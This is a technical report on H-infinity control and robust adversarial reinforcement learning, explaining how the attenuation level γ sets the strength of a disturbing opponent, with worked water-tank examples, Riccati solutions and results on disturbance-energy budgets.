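# The attenuation level in H-infinity games and the strength of the adversary in robust reinforcement learning

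## The controller, the disturbance and the game between them

H-infinity control is a branch of control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Its controllers are designed for the worst disturbance, whereas older methods designed for the average one. Its central number, the attenuation level γ, bounds how large a system's response can be relative to the disturbance that causes it. The design problem can also be written as a game in which a controller tries to keep an objective low and an opponent picks the disturbance to raise it. In this game, γ sets how heavily the opponent is penalized for disturbing the system.

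Robust adversarial reinforcement learning borrows this game. It trains an agent, often a simulated robot, against a second learned policy that applies forces to the robot, and whoever runs the training must set a limit on those forces. Both fields therefore have to choose the strength of an opponent. This report covers control first because its mathematics is more complete.

### A system, a controller and a cost

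The standard setting is a linear system that moves in steps:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Cw

The state x is a list of numbers describing the system now (positions and velocities, say), and x⁺ is the state one step later. The controller chooses the control u, and the disturbance w represents everything else that acts on the system. A, B and C are matrices of fixed coefficients that determine how the current state, the control and the disturbance, respectively, affect the next state. Each step adds a penalty of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, a weighted sum of squares in which the matrix Q weights the state's deviation from its target (zero) and the matrix R weights the control effort.

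Suppose a pump controls the water level in a tank. Let x be the height of the water above its target, u the water the pump adds or removes in one step, and w the inflow from rain. With all coefficients equal to one, the next value of x is x⁺ = x + u + w, and the penalty for each step is x² + u².

Feedback means that the control depends on the observed state, usually as u = −Kx for some gain matrix K. The closed loop is stable if, without disturbance, the state decays to zero from any starting point, which happens exactly when every eigenvalue of A − BK has absolute value below one. In the tank, each step multiplies the leftover height by 1 − K, so any K between 0 and 2 makes the loop stable.

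The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the classical way to choose K. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, describe two versions. In one, only the starting state is random, and K minimizes the expected total cost. In the other, random noise with mean zero is added at every step, and K minimizes the average cost per step. For the tank, both give K ≈ 0.618. With independent noise of variance one, the average cost is about 1.62 per step, compared with 2.00 for K = 1, which pumps out the whole excess at once.

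Unlike independent noise, though, a week of rain does not partly cancel itself out. Under a steady inflow of one unit per step, the LQR controller lets the water settle 1.62 units too high, at a cost of 3.62 per step. The blunt rule holds it 1 unit too high, at a cost of 2 per step. LQR is optimal for the disturbances it assumes, but its objective does not account for worst cases.

### Energy, gain and the H-infinity norm

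To compare disturbances of different shapes, control theorists measure each by its energy, the sum over time of its squared size: ‖w‖² = Σ|wₖ|². They do the same for an output z, which stacks the weighted state and control so that |z|² equals the cost of a step. Start the system at rest, with x = 0, and apply some disturbance. The ratio ‖z‖/‖w‖ is the gain for that disturbance. The H-infinity norm of the closed loop is the largest such gain:

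‖T‖∞ = sup ‖z‖/‖w‖, over all nonzero w of finite energy

(T denotes the map from disturbance to output. The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound, which no single disturbance need attain.)

*State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover and Khargonekar, 1989) starts from an equivalent definition in terms of frequencies. The norm is the largest factor by which the system amplifies a sine wave of any frequency. If the system has several inputs and outputs, the maximum is taken over input directions as well as frequencies.

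In the tank under LQR, a single burst of rain has a gain of about 1.27, and a long inflow that switches sign at every step has a gain of about 0.85. The worst case is steady rain, whose gain rises towards 1.90 the longer it lasts, so the H-infinity norm is 1.90. For K = 1 the norm is √2, about 1.41, and no other K gives a lower one. K = 1 therefore has a better worst case than LQR but somewhat worse average performance.

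The design demand is a bound on this norm. In words: whatever the disturbance, the output must be at most γ times as large. As an inequality:

‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ for every w of finite energy

Some authors, including Doyle and colleagues, require a norm strictly below γ, a difference that matters only when the norm equals γ. Both tank controllers meet γ = 2, but LQR does not meet γ = 1.5. No controller meets γ = 1.3, because the smallest achievable level, called the optimal attenuation level γ*, is √2 for this tank.

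Rain is an outside force, but the same demand also covers errors in the model. Morimoto and Doya (2000) explain in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that when the real plant departs from the model, the effect is the same as a disturbance that some unknown mechanism generates from the system's own output. The small gain theorem then guarantees stability as long as the loop's gain is at most γ and the unknown mechanism is stable with gain below 1/γ. A smaller γ therefore allows a larger modelling error. Such errors tend to push the same way for many steps in a row, a pattern that independent noise doesn't capture.

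### From a bound to a game

Square both sides of the demand and bring everything to the left:

Σ(|zₖ|² − γ²|wₖ|²) ≤ 0 for every w

The left side can be read as the payoff of a zero-sum game. The controller picks a feedback rule to make the payoff small, and the disturbance player picks w to make it large. The disturbance's energy has no cap, but each unit of it reduces the payoff by γ².

Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, states the equivalence for continuous time. Some controller keeps the norm at or below γ if and only if

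inf sup Σ(|zₖ|² − γ²|wₖ|²) ≤ 0

where the infimum ("inf", the greatest lower bound) runs over controllers, the supremum runs over disturbances, and an integral replaces the sum. Looking for the smallest possible norm directly is the harder problem. Fixing γ first and asking whether it is attainable leads to a game with a known method of solution. From rest, the disturbance player can always secure a payoff of zero by doing nothing, so whenever the demand is feasible the left side is exactly zero.

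The opponent is a fiction. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II*, object that physical disturbances have no knowledge of their own past and do not ration a stock of energy to do the most damage. They prefer a separate bound at each step. Their objection concerns how cautious the resulting controller is. The guarantee still stands, because a bound that holds against an opponent choosing the worst disturbance also holds against rain. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how closely real disturbances resemble the bad patterns. In the tank the resemblance is fairly close, because steady rain is common.

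### Value, saddle point and the Riccati equation

The order of the two optimizations can matter. If the controller must commit to a rule first and the disturbance player responds to it, the best payoff the controller can guarantee is the upper value, the "inf sup" above. Reversing the order gives the lower value, "sup inf", which is never larger than the upper value. If the two are equal, that number is the value of the game. They need not both be finite. For example, Zhang, Deng and Xi give a linear-quadratic game that has a lower value but no upper value.

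A saddle point is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. When one exists, its payoff is the value of the game. The converse can fail. Bernhard points out that a game of infinite length may have a value even though the natural pair of feedback rules is not a saddle point. Whether a saddle point exists also depends on what the players observe. A game can have one when the controller reacts to the state but none when the controller fixes its whole schedule in advance.

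The Riccati equation is the tool that computes all this. Suppose the game from the next step onward is worth (x⁺)ᵀPx⁺ for some symmetric matrix P. The current step then poses a small problem: choose u to minimize, and w to maximize,

|z|² − γ²|w|² + (x⁺)ᵀPx⁺

Everything in it is quadratic, so both best choices are linear in x, and the result is again a quadratic in x with a new matrix. The Riccati equation is the rule that turns the old matrix into the new one. In a game with a fixed end, the rule runs backward from the last step. In an endless game, one looks for a P that the rule leaves unchanged:

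P = Q + AᵀPΛ⁻¹A, with Λ = I + (BR⁻¹Bᵀ − γ⁻²CCᵀ)P

Deleting the term with γ, which represents the disturbance player's influence, leaves the equation for LQR. This term has the opposite sign to the control term, so, as Doyle and colleagues note, we cannot assume that a solution exists as we can in the ordinary problem. The small problem at each step must also be well posed. This requires the penalty on the disturbance player's energy to exceed what the player gains by using it, which means that γ²I − CᵀPC must be positive definite (in the tank, P < γ²).

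For the tank with γ = 2, the equation becomes P = 1 + P/(1 + 0.75P), and its positive solution is P ≈ 1.758. The controller plays u ≈ −0.758x, a slightly stronger correction than LQR's. The disturbance player plays w ≈ 0.190x, which pushes the water away from the target in proportion to the error. If the water starts one unit too high, the value of the game is 1.758. The payoff drops to 1.673 if the disturbance player stays idle, and rises to 1.839 if the controller uses the LQR rule while the disturbance player keeps its own. Each player does worse by changing its rule alone, as a saddle point requires.

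### Reinforcement learning and the trained adversary

Reinforcement learning finds controllers, called policies, by trial and error. A policy is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. After each action the environment returns a number called a reward, and the learner tries to maximize the total, so a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. Most of the trials run in a simulator, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, because failures there do not damage the real robot.

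The policy gradient method is a common way to improve the policy. It estimates how the total reward would change with each policy parameter, takes a small step to increase the reward, and repeats. Hu and colleagues write the same update for a linear controller K with a cost J, in which the new K is the old K minus a step size times the gradient of J. The tank's LQR gain could be computed this way or from a Riccati equation.

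A policy that does well in the simulator may fail on the real machine, where friction or masses differ. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats this difference as a disturbance, much as control theorists do. Higher friction, for instance, acts like extra forces at the points of contact, opposing the motion. There are too many possible forces to try them all, so a second policy, the adversary, learns which ones lower the agent's reward. In the basic arrangement, the adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, which makes the training a zero-sum game between two learners.

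The two fields use the symbol γ differently. In reinforcement learning it nearly always means the discount factor, a number (usually just below one) that makes later rewards count for less, and Pinto and colleagues use it that way. In H-infinity control it means the attenuation level, and Morimoto and Doya use it in that sense although they are writing about reinforcement learning. From here on, γ means only the attenuation level, and "discount factor" is written out.

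### Where the idea came from

Worst-case design is older than H-infinity control. In the 1960s, several researchers tried to use game theory to design robust controllers. According to *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008), these attempts produced no sufficiently general method because the theory of games played over time was still at an early stage, especially in its treatment of what each player knows.

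The revival came from Zames (1981), *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, which worked with frequencies and did not treat control as a game. The dominant methods of the time assumed one known disturbance spectrum, or one random process with known statistics. Zames wanted to handle disturbances known only to belong to some set, such as the many narrow-band signals an audio system may have to carry. He therefore measured a feedback system by its largest amplification.

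Early solutions of this problem involved several Riccati equations of growing size and very complicated controllers. In 1989 Doyle and colleagues reduced the general case to two Riccati equations of the type used in linear-quadratic games. *Discrete time H control* (1989) derived directly from game theory the controllers for systems that move in discrete steps. Başar and Bernhard then made the game the foundation of the whole subject in their book *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*. Başar dates its first edition to 1991 in *Publications of Tamer Başar*.

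Morimoto and Doya brought the game into reinforcement learning by training an "actor" against a "disturber", with a reward that included γ² times the disturbance energy. On a pendulum linearized near its upright position, the value function they learned converged to the solution of the Riccati equation. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) notes that the method came without theoretical analysis. Pinto and colleagues, who cite Başar and Bernhard's book for the idea that modelling errors act as extra forces, extended the approach to deep neural networks and simulated walking robots. Başar himself later studied adversarial training with Zhang and Hu. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, they tested it on linear quadratic systems, for which the solutions were already known from control theory.

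## How the attenuation level limits the disturbance

The penalty of γ² per unit of energy limits the disturbance without capping it, because the adversary stops adding energy when the penalty on one more unit would exceed the gain from it. A fixed cap would be a hard constraint. Control theorists call an objective with such a penalty "soft-constrained", a term still used in works such as *Soft-constrained output feedback guaranteed cost equilibria* (2024).

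For the same attenuation level γ, the disturbance's energy can be very small or very large, depending on where the system starts and how close γ is to γ*.

### One step against the disturbance player

As before, let the value of the rest of the game be a quadratic in the next state, (x⁺)ᵀMx⁺. The matrix M takes the place of P from the endless game, but in a game with a fixed end it changes from step to step. To keep the algebra short, let the disturbance enter the state directly, so that x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w.

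The controller moves first. Once it has chosen u, the state would land at y = Ax + Bu if nothing disturbed it. The disturbance player then picks w to maximize

(y + w)ᵀM(y + w) − γ²|w|²

The first term is the cost still to come, which a push in the right direction increases, and the second is the charge. At the maximum, a little more disturbance would raise both terms equally:

M(y + w) = γ²w

Solving for w gives the worst disturbance:

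w* = (γ²I − M)⁻¹M(Ax + Bu)

This is a maximum as long as γ²I − M is positive definite; otherwise the gain from pushing can outrun the charge.

The formula puts no upper limit on the disturbance. The worst disturbance is proportional to y, so if the state would land twice as far from its target, the push is twice as large and has four times the energy. γ sets the constant of proportionality. In the tank, M is a single number and w* = My/(γ² − M), so the constant rises steeply as γ² falls towards M. With M = 1.758, the push is 0.78 times y at γ = 2 but 3.6 times y at γ = 1.5, because the denominator shrinks from 2.24 to 0.49. In the endless game, M also grows as γ falls, which raises the push at γ = 1.5 to 6.1 times y.

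Putting w* back into the objective leaves yᵀFy, where

F = γ²M(γ²I − M)⁻¹

F is larger than M. (In one dimension, 1/F = 1/M − 1/γ².) As far as the controller is concerned, then, all the opponent does in this step is make the landing point more expensive. What remains is an ordinary LQR step with F in place of M, and its solution is

u* = −(R + BᵀFB)⁻¹BᵀFAx

For the tank at γ = 2, F is 3.137, and the formula gives the same gain as before, 0.758. The controller alone would lower the water to 0.242x, but the disturbance player raises it to about 0.43x by the end of the step.

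### Why a very large γ gives back LQR

As γ grows, w* shrinks to zero and F shrinks to M, so each step approaches the LQR step. In *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*, Rawlings and Mannini (2025) show the same limit in the Riccati equation, where the disturbance's contribution vanishes as the penalty on it goes to infinity. For the tank, P falls from 2 at γ* = √2 to 1.758 at γ = 2 and 1.623 at γ = 10, approaching the LQR value of 1.618.

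A large attenuation level describes a weak adversary, because it penalizes disturbances heavily. It does not mean that the controller is prepared for large disturbances. LQR is the controller for an adversary that applies no disturbance.

Any finite γ makes the game's controller differ from the LQR controller, even when LQR already meets the demand. Solving the game at a chosen γ therefore gives a controller that meets the demand, but not necessarily the one with the lowest average cost. In the tank example, LQR has a norm of 1.90 and so already meets γ = 2. The game at that level gives a gain of 0.758, which lowers the norm to 1.65 but raises the average cost under independent noise from 1.62 to 1.67.

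### The guarantee from a start at rest

The single step also yields the bound on the gain. Let the controller follow its rule from the endless game, where M and P are the same matrix. Since w* is the best reply to that rule, no other disturbance can bring the disturbance player more. For every w, therefore,

|z|² − γ²|w|² + (x⁺)ᵀPx⁺ ≤ xᵀPx

Write one such inequality for each step and add them up. The value at the end of each step cancels against the value at the start of the next, and only the first and last remain:

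Σ|zₖ|² ≤ γ²Σ|wₖ|² + x₀ᵀPx₀ − x_NᵀPx_N

Here x_N is the final state. The last term only makes the right side smaller, so the inequality still holds without it. If the system starts at rest, x₀ᵀPx₀ is zero too, and what is left is

‖z‖² ≤ γ²‖w‖²

If the system starts at rest, the design keeps the output energy to at most γ² times the disturbance energy. Otherwise, the bound increases by x₀ᵀPx₀, which is 1.758 when γ = 2 and a tank starts one unit too high.

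An exact version in continuous time shows how loose the bound is. Stan (2009), in *H∞ optimal control*, completes the square in the Riccati equation and integrates over time. Keeping the term for the starting state, the result is

‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖² = x₀ᵀPx₀ + ‖u − u*‖² − γ²‖w − w*‖²

for any signals u and w that let the state return to zero, where u* and w* are what the two players' rules prescribe for the current state. (The control weight R is the identity here.) If the controller follows its rule, the middle term on the right disappears. The output energy then falls short of its bound by exactly γ² times the squared distance between the actual disturbance and the worst one.

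The worst disturbance, w*, is proportional to the state, so it is zero when the tank is settled. As long as γ is above γ*, any rain on a settled tank therefore gives the adversary a negative payoff.

In the tank at γ = 2, a steady inflow of one unit per step gives a long-run cost of 2.74 per step, below the bound of 4. A steady inflow is also the worst case for this controller, so the actual H-infinity norm is √2.74, or about 1.65. The gap between the norm and γ disappears as γ approaches γ*, where the game gives K = 1.

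### A game solved by hand

Continuous time gives formulas short enough to show how the spent energy depends on γ. Let the water level obey

x' = u + w

where x' is the rate at which the level changes, and let the payoff be the integral of x² + u² − γ²w² from now on, without end. Suppose that the game is worth Px₀² from the starting level x₀. When R is the identity, the continuous-time Riccati equation reads AᵀP + PA + Q = P(BBᵀ − γ⁻²CCᵀ)P, as Frazzoli (2011), in *H∞ Synthesis*, derives it. In this example A is zero and the other coefficients are one, which leaves

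1 = (1 − γ⁻²)P², so P = (1 − γ⁻²)^(−1/2)

The formula holds only for γ > 1, and γ* is 1 for this system. No controller attains that level, because the norm under u = −kx is √(1 + 1/k²), which approaches 1 only as the gain k goes to infinity.

The controller plays u = −Px and the disturbance player plays w = γ⁻²Px. Together they give x' = −(1 − γ⁻²)Px, which is the same as −x/P, so the level decays as x₀e^(−t/P). The energy that the disturbance player chooses to spend is the integral of w² along this path:

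∫w²dt = γ⁻⁴P²x₀² ∫e^(−2t/P)dt = ½γ⁻⁴P³x₀² = x₀² · γ⁻⁴/(2(1 − γ⁻²)^(3/2))

For a start one unit too high, the numbers are these:

| γ | Value of the game, P | Disturbance rule | Energy spent on w | Energy of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (LQR) | 1 | w = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.155 | w = 0.29x | 0.048 | 1.35 |
| 1.1 | 2.400 | w = 1.98x | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| 1.01 | 7.124 | w = 6.98x | 174 | 184 |

In each row, the value is the output energy minus γ² times the disturbance energy. Between γ = 2 and γ = 1.01, γ² falls by a factor of about four, from 4 to 1.02, while the disturbance energy rises by a factor of about 3,600. Near γ*, the attenuation level is therefore a poor guide to how much disturbance the controller is designed for. At γ = 1.01, the pump works at 7.12 times the excess and the inflow at 6.98 times the excess. They almost cancel, so the excess shrinks slowly and both continue to use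 energy for a long time.

Below γ = √2, w = γ⁻²Px is a poor rule for the disturbance player to commit to. If the controller stopped pumping, the water level would diverge and the rule would produce ever larger pushes. The charges for these pushes would outweigh the damage, so the payoff would fall to minus infinity. The pair of rules is therefore not a saddle point, a possibility that Bernhard raises for endless games. The value is still Px₀² because the disturbance player can instead fix in advance the signal w(t) that the rule would produce along the expected path. Against that signal, −Px remains the controller's best reply.

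### The charge and the energy it buys

The column of energies is closely related to the column of values. Differentiating P with respect to γ² gives

dP/d(γ²) = −γ⁻⁴/(2(1 − γ⁻²)^(3/2))

which is minus the energy spent from x₀ = 1. A finite step shows the same thing. Raising the charge from 1.21 to 1.22 lowers P from 2.400 to 2.355, a drop of 0.0455, or 4.55 per unit of charge. Over the same interval the spent energy falls from 4.72 to 4.39, and its average is 4.55.

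In general, raising the penalty per unit of disturbance energy by a small amount δ lowers the payoff, to first order, by δ times the energy the disturbance player was already using. Both players will also adjust their strategies, but each was already making its best reply to the other, and near an optimum a small change in strategy changes the payoff only by an amount of order δ².

*Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) proves this relation for discrete-time linear systems of any dimension, over any finite number of steps. The paper uses λ for what this report calls γ². It also proves that, from the same starting state, lowering γ never reduces the disturbance's energy.

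This is the standard behaviour of a Lagrange multiplier, the tool for optimizing something under a cap. Suppose the disturbance player pays no charge but has an energy budget α, so that ‖w‖² ≤ α. Lagrange's method drops the cap, imposes a charge of λ per unit and pays back λα:

‖z‖² − λ(‖w‖² − α)

A disturbance within the budget α incurs a penalty of at most λα, which is the constant the penalized game adds back. The value of the penalized game is therefore an upper bound on the value of the budgeted game for any λ, and the λ that minimizes it gives the tightest bound. In the example, the penalized game's value is Px₀² + λα, with λ in place of γ². Its derivative with respect to λ is α minus the energy the disturbance uses, so the minimum is at the λ for which a disturbance player with no cap would choose to use exactly α.

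With x₀ = 1, a disturbance budget of 0.048 corresponds to γ = 2 and a budget of 4.7 to γ = 1.1. Mannini and Rawlings credit Zames's frequency-domain work with introducing this multiplier, which the game-theoretic papers of the 1960s and 1970s mostly did not use. They add that Zames's work also moved later research towards systems that start at rest.

### A fixed budget from rest

If the system starts at x = 0 and the controller is linear, the choice between a charge and a budget does not affect which controller is best. Doubling every wₖ doubles every zₖ, which quadruples both energies, so the worst output energy under a budget α is α times the square of the H-infinity norm. Minimizing it is therefore the same as minimizing the norm for any α. The best controller is the H-infinity controller at γ*, with a worst-case output energy of αγ*². In the tank, the rain can cause an output energy of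 at most 2 with a budget of 1 and 200 with a budget of 100, and K = 1 is the best gain in both cases.

Rawlings and Mannini reach the same conclusion using the multiplier λ. When x₀ = 0, the term containing P vanishes and only λα remains to be minimized, so the smallest admissible λ is best for every positive budget α.

Control theorists have used the same device for other hard constraints. *A game theoretic approach to the optimal control of uncertain systems* (1996) looks for the controller that performs best under the worst model error in a given set. It replaces this problem with an auxiliary game that has a soft constraint. The two problems have the same solution if the worst error lies on the boundary of the set; otherwise the method needs changes. This difficulty does not arise with an energy budget in the linear-quadratic problem because, for fixed controls, the cost is a convex function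 of the disturbance, so its maximum is always at the edge of the budget.

### A fixed budget from any other state

The scaling argument fails when the system does not start at rest, because part of the output comes from the starting state and does not grow with the disturbance. The multiplier then depends on the starting state.

With the disturbance's energy still limited to 4.7 in the game x' = u + w, a water level that starts one unit too high gives an attenuation level γ of 1.1 and a controller gain P of 2.40. If it starts two units too high, the worst disturbance at any fixed γ would use four times as much energy, so γ has to rise to 1.22 to keep it within the limit, and the gain falls to 1.74. At ten units, γ is 2.01 and the gain is 1.15. The further the water starts from its target, the less a disturbance of energy 4.7 matters, and the closer the gain comes to 1, its value under LQR.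 A controller whose gain changes with the state in this way is nonlinear, even though the system is linear and the cost is quadratic.

According to Mannini and Rawlings, Gadzhiev derived a nonlinear controller for a linear system with an energy budget in the early 1960s. In 1992, Didinsky and Başar divided the starting states into two regions but did not give an explicit controller for all of them. *Optimal Design of Disturbance Attenuation Feedback Controllers for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Mannini, Strässer and Rawlings, 2024) reduced the problem to a search over a single number, the multiplier. *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems* (Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings, 2025) gave a fuller account, and the 2026 papers turned it into a step-by-step feedback rule.

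What makes the problem hard is that a budget ties the steps together. The energy available to the disturbance player now depends on how much it has already used, so the value of the game is a function of both the state and the remaining budget. Tabulating such a function becomes impractical once the state has more than a few components. With a multiplier the remaining budget drops out of the backward calculation. For each λ, the Riccati equation runs backward through the steps and produces a matrix P(λ) for the first step. The controller then looks for the λ that minimizes

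x₀ᵀP(λ)x₀ + λα, over all λ ≥ λ₁

The bound λ₁ is the smallest charge at which the games at the individual steps remain well posed, so it is γ*² for a game of that length. Mannini and Rawlings show that the expression is convex in λ, which makes the search easy. (A separate cap on each step, by contrast, needs a separate multiplier for each step.)

### Where the linear controller is optimal

The slope of that expression is α − E(λ), where E(λ) is the energy the disturbance player would use from x₀ when the multiplier is λ. If E(λ₁) ≤ α, the expression never falls as λ rises from λ₁, so the minimum is at λ₁. Every starting state that meets this condition has the same multiplier, and the optimal controller there is the H-infinity controller at γ*, which is linear. If E(λ₁) > α, the minimum is at the λ above λ₁ for which E(λ) = α, and this λ changes with x₀.

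Since E(λ₁) is quadratic in x₀, the states that pass the test fill an ellipsoid centred on the origin, whose width grows in proportion to √α. The theorem requires that the controller can push in every direction the disturbance can and that the weights on the state are positive definite. It also has the usual requirements that control can stabilize the system and that any unstable motion affects the cost.

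Inside the ellipsoid, the penalty λ₁ alone would leave part of the disturbance budget unused. The disturbance player still uses all of it, because at λ₁ there is a direction in which extra disturbance adds exactly as much cost as the penalty subtracts. The player puts the rest of the budget in that direction, and the worst disturbance is not unique. Mannini and colleagues find that in this region the controller does strictly worse when it moves first than when it responds to a disturbance fixed in advance. Outside the ellipsoid, the order of moves makes no difference and the solution is a saddle point.

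One of their numerical examples is the tank, with all coefficients equal to one. At γ*² = 2 the Riccati equation gives P = 2, the controller plays u = −x, and the disturbance player's rule is w = x/2. The level halves at every step, so the energy is

E = x₀²(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = x₀²/3

With a budget of 1, the linear controller is therefore optimal for |x₀| ≤ √3, or about 1.73. (The papers print this interval inconsistently. The 2025 paper gives ±√3 for a game of two steps, where the test yields ±1.79, and a 2026 paper gives ±2 for the endless game, where it yields ±√3.) Solving E(λ) = 1 for starting levels further out shows how the controller changes in the endless game:

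| Starting level | Matching attenuation level γ | Controller's gain K |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 1.87 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 0.685 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 0.625 |
| limit (LQR) | ∞ | 0.618 |

Close to the target, the best rule for the tank is to pump out the whole excess. Far from it, the known excess matters much more than the rain still to come, and the best gain is nearly that of LQR. Mannini and colleagues prove in general that, with the budget held fixed, the solution approaches LQR for large starting states. The gain depends on the ratio |x₀|/√α, so shrinking the budget has the same effect on it as moving the start further away. In the two-step game with a starting state of 4, the first control is about −2.5 when the budget is close to zero. It changes to −4 as the budget increases and then stays there, because the start now lies inside the ellipsoid.

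### Systems with no linear region

For some systems the ellipsoid shrinks to a single point. Mannini and colleagues give the example x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w with a cost of 0.2x² + u² per step. The system's H-infinity gain is 0.4 and its LQR gain is 0.1. In a 1,500-step game, which approximates an infinite-horizon one, the H-infinity gain was optimal only at x₀ = 0.

This is because the disturbance's energy in the tank stays finite all the way down to γ*, where it is x₀²/3, so a large enough budget covers it. In the other system, the energy grows without limit as γ falls to γ*. At γ*, the two players' rules exactly offset the natural decay of the state, so the disturbance would continue forever, and no finite budget is enough unless the state starts at rest. The game x' = u + w behaves the same way, as its energy of 174 at γ = 1.01 suggests.

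Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-B*, call such systems degenerate and give a test for them. The test is to solve the endless game from rest for the smallest charge λ and its matrix P, then compare λ with the largest eigenvalue of CᵀPC. In the tank both are 2, so the system is nondegenerate. In the other example λ is 0.444 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.4, so the system is degenerate. Over any finite number of steps, a degenerate system that meets the theorem's conditions still has a linear region, but that region shrinks as the game gets longer.

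### Using a budget in practice

A controller for a fixed budget has to track how much of the budget remains. After each step it can calculate the disturbance from the new state, subtract its energy from the remaining budget, and search for λ again. If the disturbance follows the worst-case plan from a start outside the linear region, the remaining budget and the state shrink together and λ stays the same. After any other disturbance, the old λ is no longer correct. Once the budget has run out, the controller is LQR. The extra computation is modest. Mannini and Rawlings needed about ten seconds per step for a system with 300 state variables, 300 controls and 300 disturbances.

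Choosing α is harder, since the disturbance's remaining energy is unknown in practice. If the budget is set too low, the controller ends up using LQR while disturbances are still arriving. A controller from the game that penalizes disturbance energy doesn't need this estimate. It uses the same gain in every state, which is too cautious for a known large deviation and a small budget, but its bound holds for a disturbance of any energy.

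Rawlings and Mannini compared their worst-case controller with LQR under ordinary disturbances. They simulated a car's suspension on roads with bumps, ramps and vibrations, and a chemical reactor with changes in its feed. LQR did better in about 70 percent of the cases for both systems. This is not surprising, since few of these disturbances resemble the worst case. The percentages also do not show how large the differences in performance were.

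## What goes wrong below the optimal level

As γ falls towards γ*, the disturbance player usually uses more and more energy, but the game keeps a finite value. Below γ*, the game has no finite value, because the disturbance player can make the payoff arbitrarily large whatever rule the controller follows. The position of this sharp threshold depends on the system, the length of the game and what the controller observes.

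### The exact definition of γ*

For a system that starts at rest, Pan and Başar (1994), in *Robustness of Minimax Controllers to Nonlinear Perturbations*, define γ* as the lowest worst-case gain that controllers can reach or approach:

γ* = inf sup ‖z‖/‖w‖

Bernhard defines it through the game instead, as the infimum of all γ for which

inf sup (‖z‖² − γ²‖w‖²) < ∞

The definitions agree because the payoff from rest grows with the square of the disturbance. Suppose that, under some linear controller, a disturbance with a gain slightly above γ produces a payoff of 0.01 from rest. Making the disturbance ten times larger raises the payoff to 1, and making it a thousand times larger raises the payoff to 10,000. The best payoff from rest against a linear controller is therefore either zero or infinite. A different starting state adds terms that grow at most in proportion to the disturbance. The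 quadratic term eventually outweighs them, so γ* is the same for every starting state.

The definition uses an infimum because in some systems, such as the endless game x' = u + w, no controller attains γ*.

### When a push earns more than it costs

Take one step of the tank game again. The rest of the game is worth M times the square of the next water level, and the level would land at y without a disturbance. The part of the payoff that depends on w is M(y + w)² − γ²w², which multiplies out to

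(M − γ²)w² + 2Myw + My²

If M is below γ², this is a parabola that opens downward, and the disturbance player does best at its peak. If M is above γ², the parabola opens upward, and increasing the disturbance eventually raises the cost by more than it raises the player's penalty, by a margin that keeps growing. The controller cannot prevent this, because u changes only y, and y does not appear in the coefficient of w². The best disturbance is therefore unbounded, and the upper value is infinite.

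With several state variables, a single eigenvalue of M above γ² is enough to make the objective unbounded. The matrix γ²I − M is then no longer positive definite, and the disturbance player can increase the objective indefinitely by choosing larger and larger disturbances along the corresponding eigenvector.

In the borderline case M = γ², the w² term vanishes, leaving 2Myw, which is still unbounded in w unless y = 0. The controller therefore has to bring the level exactly to its target. In the endless tank game, M reaches γ² at γ = √2, so the optimal gain there is 1.

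M grows with the number of steps left, because a disturbance can do more damage when more of the game remains. Suppose the tank game also penalizes the final level by x², and set γ = 1.3, so that the penalty on the disturbance is 1.69 per unit of energy. Before the last push, M is 1 and the game is well posed. One step earlier, M is 1.710, and a push of size w yields a surplus of 0.020w², which is 2 for a push of 10 and 200 for a push of 100. The threshold γ* is 1 for a game of one step, 1.31 for two steps and 1.39 for three, and it approaches 1.41 as the game gets longer.

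### The length of the game

Continuous time gives an exact formula for this dependence. Let the water level obey x' = u + w, as before, but let the game stop at time T, with no charge for the final level. Write τ for the time still to go and Px² for the value. The Riccati equation is

dP/dτ = 1 − P² + γ⁻²P², with P = 0 at τ = 0

The 1 comes from the penalty on the level, −P² from the controller's work and γ⁻²P² from the disturbance player's. For γ above 1 the controller's term is the larger, and P levels off at its value in the endless game. At γ = 1 the two terms cancel and P = τ. For γ below 1 the disturbance player's term is larger. With κ² = γ⁻² − 1, the equation and its solution become

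dP/dτ = 1 + κ²P², so P = tan(κτ)/κ

P grows faster as it gets larger, and it becomes infinite at τ = π/(2κ), a time that control theorists call a conjugate point. At γ = 0.8, for example, κ is 0.75. P is then 1.24 with one unit of time to go, 2.79 with 1.5 units and 18.8 with two, and it becomes infinite with 2.09 units to go.

The game has a finite value as long as it ends before the solution blows up, that is, if T < π/(2κ). Solving for γ gives the optimal attenuation level:

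γ*(T) = 1/√(1 + (π/2T)²)

This is 0.54 for T = 1 and 0.95 for T = 5, and it tends to 1 as T grows. A lower γ is possible in a short game because the disturbance affects the level only by accumulating. Without pumping, a steady inflow of one unit produces an output energy one third of its own if it lasts one unit of time, and more than eight times its own if it lasts five.

When the game starts from rest and lasts exactly π/(2κ), the disturbance player can send in an inflow proportional to cos(κt). Against the controller's best reply, the level follows a multiple of sin(κt), and the payoff is exactly zero for every size of the inflow, the same as for doing nothing. If the game lasts any longer, the disturbance player can stretch the signal to get a positive payoff, then increase that payoff without limit by scaling the signal up. Pan and Başar state the general result for linear systems over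 a finite time, which is that below γ* the Riccati equation has at least one conjugate point within the game and the value is infinite.

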